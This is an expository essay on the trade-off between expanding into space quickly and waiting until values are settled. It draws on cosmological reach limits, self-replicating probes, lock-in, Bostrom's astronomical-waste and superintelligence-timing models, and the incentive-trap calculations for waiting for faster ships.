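# Expanding into space quickly or waiting until values are settled

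## The choice between expanding soon and waiting

Suppose a civilization can build small automated craft that travel to other galaxies and set up industry there. It could launch them this year, or first spend ten thousand years working out what it wants the new territory for. Launching now would let it reach slightly more of the universe and leave less time for anyone else to get there first, but waiting would give people longer to examine their aims. Both choices are hard to reverse, because galaxies that move out of range during the wait will stay unreachable, and settlers who have filled a galaxy according to the wrong plan may see no reason to stop following it.

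Work on the question draws on cosmology and moral philosophy. Cosmologists can estimate fairly firmly how much territory a civilization loses by delaying expansion. It is much harder to estimate how likely a civilization is to be wrong about its own aims, and whether ten thousand years of thought would correct the error. Much of the disagreement is about these last two questions.

### Why galaxies go out of reach

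Space is expanding, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The expansion is speeding up. If it were slowing down enough, a traveller could in principle reach any galaxy eventually. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the acceleration is caused by a constant "dark energy" that fills space, and cosmic distances will in the long run double about every 12 billion years.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far anyone could still get. He uses comoving distance, which factors out the expansion by measuring against a grid that stretches along with the galaxies, marked in today's light-years. A craft that leaves now (time $t_0$) and keeps up a steady speed $u$ will in the end cover a comoving distance of

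$$\chi = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{u\,dt}{a(t)}$$

where $a(t)$ is the scale of space relative to today. As $a(t)$ grows, each further year of flight adds less. When the universe is 150 billion years old, $a(t)$ will be about 2,750, so a light-year of travel will gain only 1/2,750 of a light-year on the grid. The total therefore has a ceiling. For light leaving Earth today the ceiling is about 16.5 billion light-years.

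Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe, the region that something leaving here today at the speed of light could still reach. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. We see the other galaxies by light that left them long ago, but nothing sent now will ever reach them. The reachable radius is proportional to a craft's speed, and the reachable volume to the cube of that speed, so a fleet limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only about a thousandth of the matter in the affectable universe.

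The edge of the reachable region is also closing in, currently by about one light-year per year. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, so those will stay within reach, but in roughly 150 billion years they will be the only other galaxies that can still be reached.

A craft travelling at light speed can return or send signals home from up to about 8.2 billion light-years away, half the radius of the reachable universe. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Settlers who go farther can still receive messages from home for a time, but their replies will never arrive.

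All of this depends on ΛCDM, which fixes $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, at −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put $w$ within about 10% of that value. If $w$ is between −1 and −1/3, the reachable region is still finite. If $w$ is above −1/3, that limit disappears, and so does most of the cosmological reason to hurry. If $w$ is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization would have far less time for everything, including reflection.

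### Self-replicating probes

The usual proposal for settling other galaxies is to send a self-replicating probe, a small automated craft that builds industry and copies of itself from local material at its destination. Shipping a whole society between galaxies would take far more resources. The probe is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on self-reproducing machines appeared posthumously in 1966.

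*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how such a craft might work. A launcher at home accelerates the probe, which coasts, brakes near its target, lands on an asteroid (the most widely available landing site), sets out solar collectors and starts extracting material. It carries a universal constructor, a machine that can make many kinds of thing, including other constructors. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper limit for the payload's weight, 500 tons, from an early engineering study, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), which sketched a design with a generation time of around a thousand years. Their own model payload weighs 30 grams. They support this figure by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a very large acorn factory. The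 comparison is suggestive, though an acorn has soil, air and water to work with. For the 30-gram figure, they explicitly assume that people will eventually be able to do by design whatever nature can do.

One successful launch could be enough to settle a whole galaxy because self-copying probes multiply exponentially. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If every probe makes one copy of itself per generation, the probes outnumber the stars after 38 generations, or 38,000 years of copying if each generation takes a thousand years. Crossing the galaxy takes far longer, so the total time depends mostly on flight time. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a range of 50 million to one billion years for settling the galactic disk. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* reports the physicist Frank Tipler's 1980 estimate of 4 million to 300 million years, depending on the speed of the probes. Both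 ranges are shorter than the galaxy's age of around 10 billion years.

Travel to other galaxies differs from travel to other stars mainly in taking longer. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a payload can lie inert on the journey between stars, it can probably do so between galaxies. They estimate that launching payloads to the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) uses a simple model in which expansion fronts move at a tenth of light speed and could have begun 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would be full by today if such fronts had started at a rate of only about one per million galaxies.

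Some people doubt that self-replicating probes could spread widely. Most of them have been trying to explain why no alien probe has turned up in the solar system, when calculations make it look easy for one to get here. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that lines of probes would face the same limits on long-term survival as biological organisms, so spreading widely might be about as hard for a machine as for a species. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres* (2016) points to a trade-off between fast replication and accumulating copying errors. It argues that engineers want results within their own lifetimes, so they will choose speed and settle for probes that can replicate only enough to meet their own civilization's needs. Each civilization would then have only a small sphere of probes around it. But *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that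 expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail, and that protecting their instructions against corruption removes the cumulative errors.

The argument that engineers would want results within their lifetimes is weak here, because a civilization prepared to think for ten thousand years before launching would not be that impatient. The doubt about whether the probes would survive is harder to dismiss, since nobody has built such a probe or run one for a thousand years, let alone a billion. People debating the timing mostly assume the probes are feasible and ask what they should be for.

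### Lock-in

The worry about haste arises because a probe that can copy its blueprints faithfully can copy its aims faithfully too. The standard term for this worry is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an observer much better informed than anyone alive, who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course. When the feature is the values that powerful actors hold, the paper calls this global value lock-in.

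Human extinction is one of their examples. Another, closer to this subject, is many independent groups sending colonization waves in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently infeasible. Even if none of these groups had bad values, nobody could ever again speak for all of them.

Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilization's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires saying who has the power to change what. A ruler, for example, may be able to reform but certain not to. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same point and adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary cases where early events shape later ones. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the probabilistic definition has a drawback, which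 is that it groups a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions with a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is now unlikely to change its mind. Showing that a launch would cause lock-in is therefore not enough to object to it, since the launch after ten thousand years is meant to cause lock-in too, and probably would.

### What "settled values" could mean

Waiting is supposed to reduce the risk of spreading mistaken values, which in this debate are goals that the people who launched the expansion would reject with more information and reflection. But people who recommend waiting until values are "settled" can mean different things, and each meaning implies a different time to stop waiting.

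"Settled" could mean that inquiry has found the moral truth, or at least that careful inquirers have stopped disagreeing. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that all philosophically ambitious institutions would eventually converge on very similar behaviour from a wide range of starting points, perhaps because there are moral facts to find. But a civilization waiting for convergence could wait forever, or it could mistake conformity for discovery. Forethought raises a version of the second worry. If moral progress depends on new generations growing up without the convictions of the old, then people who can design their successors' values may stop that progress while everyone feels sure their values are right.

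Values could also count as settled if groups that still disagree about ethics agreed on what to do with the galaxies and on a way to enforce the bargain. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems built to carry out the compromise could enforce it, since each side could then rely on the other to keep its word. A practical advantage of this standard is that people can tell when they have reached an agreement. But an agreement doesn't guarantee good terms, particularly for anyone left out of the negotiations.

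On the least demanding reading of "settled values", a civilization only needs a procedure it trusts for making decisions, even if it hasn't made them yet. It would build institutions that resist all pressure to change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. These institutions might be in place long before people agree about ethics. But the procedure has to keep operating after the probes launch, so the civilization must either send it with them or run it at home and transmit the results.

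Values may settle gradually rather than on a single day. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that grows more confident in its values over hundreds of years and becomes steadily less likely to depart from them. In that case, waiting until values are settled means choosing a level of confidence at which to stop waiting.

### Four quantities and three strategies

The choice turns on four quantities. A rough formula shows how they combine, if waiting lasts $T$ years:

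$$\frac{V_{\text{wait}}}{V_{\text{now}}} = (1-D)\;e^{-hT}\;(1-R)\;\frac{q_T}{q_0}$$

$D$ is the share of achievable value lost because expansion starts later. Ord estimates that the affectable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a delay of ten thousand years would lose about two parts in a million. The number would be different for someone who also counts the starlight wasted or the lives not lived during the delay.

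The gain from reflection is the ratio $q_T/q_0$, where $q_T$ is the worth of a settled galaxy under the aims people would hold after waiting, and $q_0$ is its worth under the aims they hold today. The gain depends on how likely today's aims are to be mistaken, how much value a mistake would lose, and whether people who discovered the mistake would act on it. Nobody has measured any of these.

The hazard rate, $h$, is the chance per year that a waiting civilization suffers a catastrophe or loses the ability to choose. Even a rate of one in a million per year, picked only for illustration, adds up to about a 1% chance of disaster over ten thousand years, which is five thousand times the loss from the delay itself. If there are no rivals, reflection would then have to make each galaxy roughly 1% better to make the wait worthwhile.

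$R$ is the share that rivals take because of the delay. These rivals might be aliens or a faction of the same civilization that declines to wait. Forethought's essay estimates a chance of around 50% that alien civilizations would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. Under defence-dominance, a condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it, whoever arrives first at a star system may be able to keep it from latecomers indefinitely. How much of $R$ counts as a loss depends on what the rivals would do with the territory.

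The formula assumes that value adds up galaxy by galaxy, and that a galaxy settled under mistaken values is better than an empty one. If such a galaxy could be worse than an empty one, the ratio no longer makes sense. One then has to compare total values instead, and launching now could do harm.

Writers have proposed three broad strategies. A civilization can launch now and develop whatever its probes reach according to the best aims it has. It can wait, keep everyone from launching, and spend the time on safety and moral inquiry. Or it can launch probes that can be corrected later. This third idea is nearly as old as the modern debate about probes. *More Recent Developments* recounts, in a history of self-reproducing machines, that Tipler remarked in 1980 that a von Neumann probe never becomes obsolete because its makers can instruct it by radio after it arrives. Forethought's essay describes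 craft that would build an array of radio telescopes at their destination to receive such instructions. In the most cautious version, the probe secures a foothold and develops nothing until instructions come. In looser versions, the settlers start building and keep revising their aims. The people sending corrections would never learn the results in the roughly seven-eighths of the affectable universe that lies more than halfway to its edge.

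## Bostrom's calculation of what delay costs

The best-known estimate of what is lost by waiting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The energy that stars radiate before anyone arrives to use it can't be recovered, and in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many human lives it could have supported. He concluded that speed hardly matters compared with safety, even though the number of lives is enormous.

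### Lives lost per century

Bostrom begins with an earlier estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who used the rate at which entropy increases to suggest that each century of delay loses at least 10<sup>46</sup> potential lives. Bostrom wanted a lower bound and thought this figure unsuitable because it assumes that a civilization could put all the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He instead based his count on machines that engineers had at least outlined.

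His count covers the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He takes it to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computing structure drawing on one star could, on the estimate he uses, perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer, and he thinks simulating a convincing environment for it would add little. So the number of minds the supercluster could run at once is

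$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses about 10<sup>38</sup> lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. (A century has about 3 billion seconds, so 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> would be closer, but the inputs are far too rough for that to matter.)

Bostrom also offers a biological version for readers who doubt that a simulated brain has experiences. He supposes that an average star could sustain 10<sup>10</sup> people. The supercluster would then hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The two versions differ by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, but Bostrom says that the exact numbers don't matter, since even the smaller one is huge.

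Bostrom stops at the supercluster because it is big enough to make his point, and because in a larger region it is harder to be sure that no alien civilization will get there first. The supercluster's galaxies will stay within reach for tens of billions of years, so the 10<sup>38</sup> lives are all lost because the energy of stars goes unused, and none because galaxies move out of reach.

### Why the number drops out

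Taken alone, the estimate suggests that bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But every one of those lives also depends on settlement happening at all. Suppose it happens with probability $p$, and that the settled stars could then support $n$ lives a year until some distant date $L$ years from now. Starting $T$ years late leaves an expected total of roughly $p\,n\,(L-T)$ lives. A precaution that causes the delay but raises the probability by $\Delta$ is worth taking if

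$$(p+\Delta)\,n\,(L-T) > p\,n\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T < \frac{\Delta}{p+\Delta}\,L$$

The number of lives, $n$, cancels, so the comparison is the same whether a second's delay loses ten trillion lives or 10<sup>29</sup>. It depends on the length of the delay as a share of the time available.

Bostrom's premise is that galaxies last for billions of years. If $L$ is one billion years and $\Delta$ is one percentage point, the acceptable delay is at least 10 million years, whatever the starting probability. This matches Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. With a 50% starting chance of success, the same percentage point would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years.

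Bostrom defines existential risk as the risk of an outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. People can realistically cause or prevent delays of years or decades, so he thinks that almost any effect on the probability of success outweighs any effect on its date, and that a utilitarian can replace the aim of maximizing welfare with the simpler aim of minimizing existential risk.

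Bostrom was writing about how fast to develop technology, which is a different decision from the one facing a civilization with probes ready to launch. But his estimate of how much delay a reduction in risk would justify still applies. Even when waiting loses very little, a civilization would have no reason to wait unless it expected to become safer or wiser by doing so.

Bostrom coined the term "astronomical waste" for the value lost by delaying expansion into space. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that writers often use the term instead for the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, as when an asteroid impact ends humanity. Bostrom thought the loss from delay was much less important.

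### The yearly loss as a fraction

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) applies the same reasoning to galaxies that recede out of reach. He argues that the loss should be judged by the share of humanity's potential that disappears, even though losing whole galaxies every year may seem to call for a desperate rush.

That share follows from the radius of the reachable region, $r$, which is 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume goes as the cube of the radius, which makes the fractional loss of volume three times the fractional loss of radius:

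$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{3\,\Delta r}{r}=\frac{3}{16.5\ \text{billion}}=\frac{1}{5.5\ \text{billion}}$$

Ord rounds this to one in five billion. Slower ships reach a smaller sphere, but its radius shrinks in the same proportion, so Ord finds very similar percentages for any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

The first three rows of the table below follow from the formula. The last two use Ord's rounded percentages because the yearly loss doesn't stay constant over such long delays. The galaxy counts assume 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, Ord's estimate before rounding.

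| Delay | Share of reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | about 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | about 3 million |
| 55 million years | 1% | about 170 million |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 3.5 billion |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | about 14 billion |

Given these percentages, even a very small benefit would justify waiting. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of surviving to the launch date by one part in five billion, or improved what the civilization did in each galaxy by that much. He thinks even tens of millions of years might not matter much proportionally, though a billion years would.

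The number of galaxies lost per year is less certain than the fraction. Ord calculates a loss of three a year from an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year (a cube a million light-years on each side). Astronomers may find many more small, faint galaxies than they have counted so far. If there were ten times as many galaxies, the yearly loss would be thirty instead of three, but the average galaxy would be smaller and the fraction lost would stay the same. Galaxies also merge over time, so the count depends on the date. Three a year is only an average, because a group of galaxies held together by gravity goes out of reach more or less as a unit. This figure is easily confused with the roughly 25 galaxies a year that come into view as the observable universe grows.

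### Stars burning in the meantime

The formula for shrinking volume leaves out the loss Bostrom counted, the fuel stars burn while nobody is using their light. Nobody seems to have measured this loss as a yearly share of all achievable value. The EA Forum entry gives a plausibility argument credited to the researcher Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be odd if cosmic processes were now destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year. According to the entry, astronomers' observations of expansion and the burning of stars fit this expectation.

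A rough allowance for the burning of stars alone is one part in 10 billion a year. Adding this to the loss from expansion brings the total to about one part in 3.5 billion a year, so the first 1% would be gone after roughly 35 million years instead of 55 million. On this allowance, the burning of stars noticeably increases the loss but doesn't change its order of magnitude.

The true loss from delay could be much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the last conventional star formation trillions of years away. Starlight may also be a minor source of energy for an advanced civilization. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole through the disk around it turns 5.7% of its mass into light. If a civilization could harness that process, all the light the stars will ever give off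 would amount to less than 2% of the energy available from the same matter, and losing some of that light before expanding would be trivial. Ord acknowledges that this engineering is speculative.

The best time to claim resources may not be the best time to use them. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years a given amount of energy could support a trillion times as much computation as it can today, if temperature were the only limit. A civilization that cared mostly about computation might therefore secure galaxies early and leave them idle for a very long time. Bostrom's figure for lives lost per century of delay would be the wrong measure for such a civilization, since it would not have been running those minds in this century. Other researchers have questioned whether waiting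 for the universe to cool helps, and Ord himself doubts that hardware could work reliably at such low temperatures, so the trillionfold gain is only an upper bound.

According to an estimate in the EA Forum entry, the expected loss from a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over ten years would be a million times as large as all these losses from ten years of delay.

### What the calculation assumes about value

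Bostrom assumes that the additional lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because he thinks any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. But people who worry about mistaken values doubt whether such a civilization would want to provide them, which his argument doesn't address.

He also assumes that value adds up across people, so that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are already happy. Bostrom argues that the loss stays enormous as long as some significant part of the good adds up this way, even if each additional billion people might add less to another part, such as diversity. Diminishing returns would still weaken the case for hurrying to distant galaxies. If value grew only with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, with a single galaxy as the zero point, losing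 1% of 20 billion galaxies would reduce the total value by about 0.04%.

Time discounting causes more trouble for Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and delay. He assumes that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. He allows that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting, but the exchange rate is much more sensitive to it. If value shrank by a constant 0.1% for every year it lay in the future, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only ten to twenty years. The figure of ten million years holds only if the discount rate is no higher than about one part in a billion a year.

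However, discounting at 0.1% would give little reason to try to reach remote galaxies, because anything that happened there a million years from now would count for almost nothing. The urgent benefits would be those close at hand. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting in ethics, and Bostrom does too, but he adds that they may have to compromise if actions can affect infinitely many people.

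### Counting only people who exist

The remaining assumption is that failing to create a happy person is a loss, which many people don't believe. Bostrom explains that on a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and nobody is wronged by never having been born. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to people already alive.

In 2003 Bostrom considered two cases. In the first, nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, so sudden extinction would deprive each living person of perhaps 40 years of life on average. This would be a terrible disaster, but he places it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, safety no longer automatically takes priority.

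But some people alive today might survive to benefit, if medicine learned to halt ageing or technology advanced very suddenly. Given the poor record of technological forecasts, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%. The benefit to those people could be vast, provided that extra resources didn't quickly stop improving a life. Safety would then matter for their sake, and so would speed, because anyone who dies of old age first gets nothing. Bostrom wrote that someone who counts all possible future people should always choose safety when the two conflict, but someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the danger of catastrophe against the danger of dying first.

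Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures this trade-off in years of life expectancy. He models when to deploy AI far more capable than people, assuming that its benefit would be medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He assumes that remaining life expectancy is 40 years without such medicine and about 1,400 with it. If the only choices are to deploy now or never, deploying increases life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

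His next model allows people to wait while the risk falls. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before deployment (1/40), $m_1$ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), $p_0$ the risk of catastrophe if deployment happens today, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Deploying after $t$ years gives an expected remaining life of

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

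The first term is the life people expect to live while waiting. The second is the long life afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the deployment. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens these waits to 11.3 and 2.6 years, according to the appendix tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The model produces waits of centuries when the initial risk is very high and falls extremely slowly, but these are still far shorter than ten million years.

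A gap this large means that people deciding for themselves may want to take risks that would be bad for humanity's long-run future. Binder (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

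The 2026 paper drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He also thinks most people, if asked, would reject a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent. A commenter on the forum version makes a related complaint about Bostrom's comparison with a patient considering risky surgery, saying that a utilitarian planner decides about the operation in this analysis and the patient's own wishes play no part.

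Bostrom anticipates some of this. He says that he is examining one perspective at a time, leaves the analysis that includes possible future people for later work, and denies that his results imply any particular policy. He also argues that concern for others roughly balances out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and younger people would accept more haste for the sake of the old. Haggstrom replies that this still covers only people alive today, and he regards the disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The disclaimers seem to mean that the paper can't settle what a society should do. But they don't remove the conflict it describes, because a person of eighty has less time to wait than a person of twenty.

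The person-affecting argument makes the medicine urgent, but it is a weaker case for launching probes than it first looks. Bostrom finds that if death rates fell sharply before deployment, people who discount the future only lightly could accept much longer delays. Galaxies are typically millions of light-years apart, so someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would die long before even the fastest probe reached most of them. Launching early to other galaxies would do almost nothing for people alive today unless they could live for millions of years, which Bostrom thinks radical technologies such as uploading minds to computers might conceivably allow.

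## Armstrong's case for waiting for faster ships

Even a civilization that was completely sure of its values could have a reason to wait, because ships that leave later may be faster. Stuart Armstrong has argued that for journeys to other galaxies, a million years of research would be worth the delay if it made the ships just 0.1% faster. His argument assumes only that reaching more galaxies, or reaching them sooner, is better, whatever anyone plans to do with them.

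### How the brakes limit the speed

The argument builds on Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan. Machines would take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn the material into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm would power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes would need no fuel to get up to speed. They would fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star.

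Stopping is harder, because nobody at the destination has built anything to catch them. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to bring the fuel along, and the amount rises steeply with speed. If $m_0$ is the mass when braking begins and $m_1$ the mass that finally comes to rest, the greatest speed $v$ from which the probe can stop is

$$v = c\,\tanh\!\left(s\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $s$ is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of $c$. Armstrong and Sandberg put $s$ at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. With a 30-gram payload, a fission rocket can stop from half the speed of light if it starts braking at about 31 tonnes. To stop from 99% of light speed it would need more mass than Jupiter has. Each kind of brake therefore has a practical top speed:

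| Brakes | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Farthest distance (light-years) | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title refers to the fusion case, which needs the most energy. This figure assumes that collectors convert a third of the sunlight and launchers waste half the energy they receive. With 500-ton payloads, the three launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

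Probes that brake with antimatter could reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes that brake with fission. Ord estimates that a delay of ten billion years would lose about 80% of the reachable volume, so a civilization that waited that long for antimatter would still reach roughly seven times as many galaxies as one that launched fission probes now and never launched again.

Armstrong and Sandberg say their most vulnerable assumptions are about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed so that one gets through, but the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, each of the most distant galaxies would require about 700 trillion probes. They concede that travel beyond the Local Group would then be problematic.

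A civilization that waits might invent better shields, or brakes that don't need rocket fuel. One such brake is a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that slows the probe by pushing against charged particles near the destination. Beren, a blogger and self-described non-physicist who has sketched a plan for settling the universe, favours this method. Armstrong and Sandberg leave magnetic sails out of their calculations to keep their design conservative.

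### When the later ship wins

Suppose one ship leaves now at speed $v_1$ and another leaves $T$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$, with both speeds given as fractions of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, the first reaches a galaxy $D$ light-years away after $D/v_1$ years, and the second after $T + D/v_2$. They arrive together at

$$D = \frac{T}{1/v_1 - 1/v_2}$$

and the later ship arrives first anywhere beyond that. For a ship at 99% of light speed and another that leaves a million years later and flies 0.1% faster, the overtaking distance is just under a billion light-years. That sounds like a serious objection to waiting, but a sphere of that radius holds only about one part in 4,500 of the affectable universe. The later ships would get to all the rest sooner. Armstrong makes an exception for the closest galaxies, where an early start matters more than speed.

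With larger improvements in speed, the later ship takes the lead much closer to home. If the first ship travels at 95% of light speed and the second leaves a million years later at 99%, the second takes the lead after about 23.5 million light-years. The Andromeda galaxy is only about 2.5 million light-years away, so the earlier ship would still get there first, by nearly 900,000 years. A reader who replied to Armstrong miscalculated the overtaking distance as 40,000 light-years. The faster ship gains that much in every million years of flight, but it starts 950,000 light-years behind.

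The distance at which later ships overtake earlier ones is proportional to the wait. With a wait of ten thousand years instead of a million, ships that were 0.1% faster would overtake the earlier ones at about 10 million light-years, which is already outside the Local Group.

Faster ships can also reach galaxies that slower ones never could. For a ship that holds a steady speed, 0.1% more speed adds 0.3% to the reachable volume, while a million years of delay removes only about 0.02%. A civilization could therefore wait about 16 million years for the extra 0.1% of speed without losing reachable volume. To make up for a ten-thousand-year wait, a ship travelling close to the speed of light would need to be only about 180 metres per second faster.

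The expansion of the universe strengthens the case for waiting if ships coast, as Armstrong and Sandberg's do. A coasting ship loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so a small increase in launch speed adds a lot of reach. In their figures, each additional tenth of a percentage point of light speed adds an average of about 12 million light-years of reach between 50% and 80% of light speed, and about 30 million between 80% and 99%. A million years of delay reduces reach by at most about one million light-years.

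### Kennedy's wait calculation

These sums show whether a particular wait would be worthwhile, but not when to stop waiting. Andrew Kennedy had already worked on that problem for the nearest stars. In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), he describes an "incentive trap" in which people keep putting off a voyage because they expect a faster ship to overtake them. He found that if speeds keep growing at a steady rate, there is a best time to leave.

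Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light-years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe when it passed Pluto. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap*, he concludes that with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and spend 145 years on the journey.

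The reasoning is short. Let $\tau_0$ be the length of the trip at today's speed and $h$ the number of years in which speed doubles. A crew that waits $t$ years arrives after a total of

$$t + \tau_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

years. At first each year of waiting takes more than a year off the trip. The total is smallest when the trip has shrunk to $h/\ln 2$ years, or about 1.44 doubling times. If speed doubles every century, that is 144 years, and the best wait for a trip that now takes 12,000 years is about 638. This matches Kennedy's result. (Growth of 1.4% a year doubles speed every century if the thing that grows is the energy available, because speed rises with the square root of energy.) Anyone who leaves earlier will be overtaken, and anyone who leaves later will arrive to find that others got there first.

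The best trip length depends only on how fast ship speeds are growing. Appell (2020), in *Q*, repeated the calculation for Proxima Centauri, starting from a speed of 24 kilometres per second, at which the trip would take 53,000 years. The best wait was 852 years, but the journey again took 144 years. A ship launched today would have an 852-year head start, and the later ship would pass it 2.3 years after setting out.

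The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and found that top speeds had grown by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting is pointless once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that the trend mixes very different vehicles, and that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue. Kennedy's original paper had already warned that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change, and he returned to the problem in *The Wait Calculation* (2013).

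This objection is weaker against Armstrong's argument, which needs only one small improvement in a million years. But the rule behind Kennedy's result still applies to galaxies. Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's research takes more than a year off the trip. For a galaxy a billion light-years away and ships already close to light speed, research has to add about 30 centimetres per second each year, which is almost exactly Armstrong's rate of 0.1% in a million years.

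If progress were much faster, the wait would be much shorter. If ships can already reach 99% of light speed and keep improving according to Heller's growth law, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 80 years for a galaxy at that distance. By then each launch would use about 1,600 times as much energy, and further improvement would save almost no time. This calculation ignores dust and braking, so it isn't a realistic schedule. But it does mean that waiting a million years, though worthwhile if progress is very slow, isn't a sensible plan.

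### Where the reason to wait runs out

Nothing travels faster than light, so the gains in speed from research have to shrink. Heller accounts for this by assuming that launch energy, rather than speed, keeps growing. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, he finds no reason to wait once ships can reach 19.6% of light speed. For 70 Ophiuchi, at 16.6 light-years, the threshold is 57%, and for much more distant targets it approaches the speed of light.

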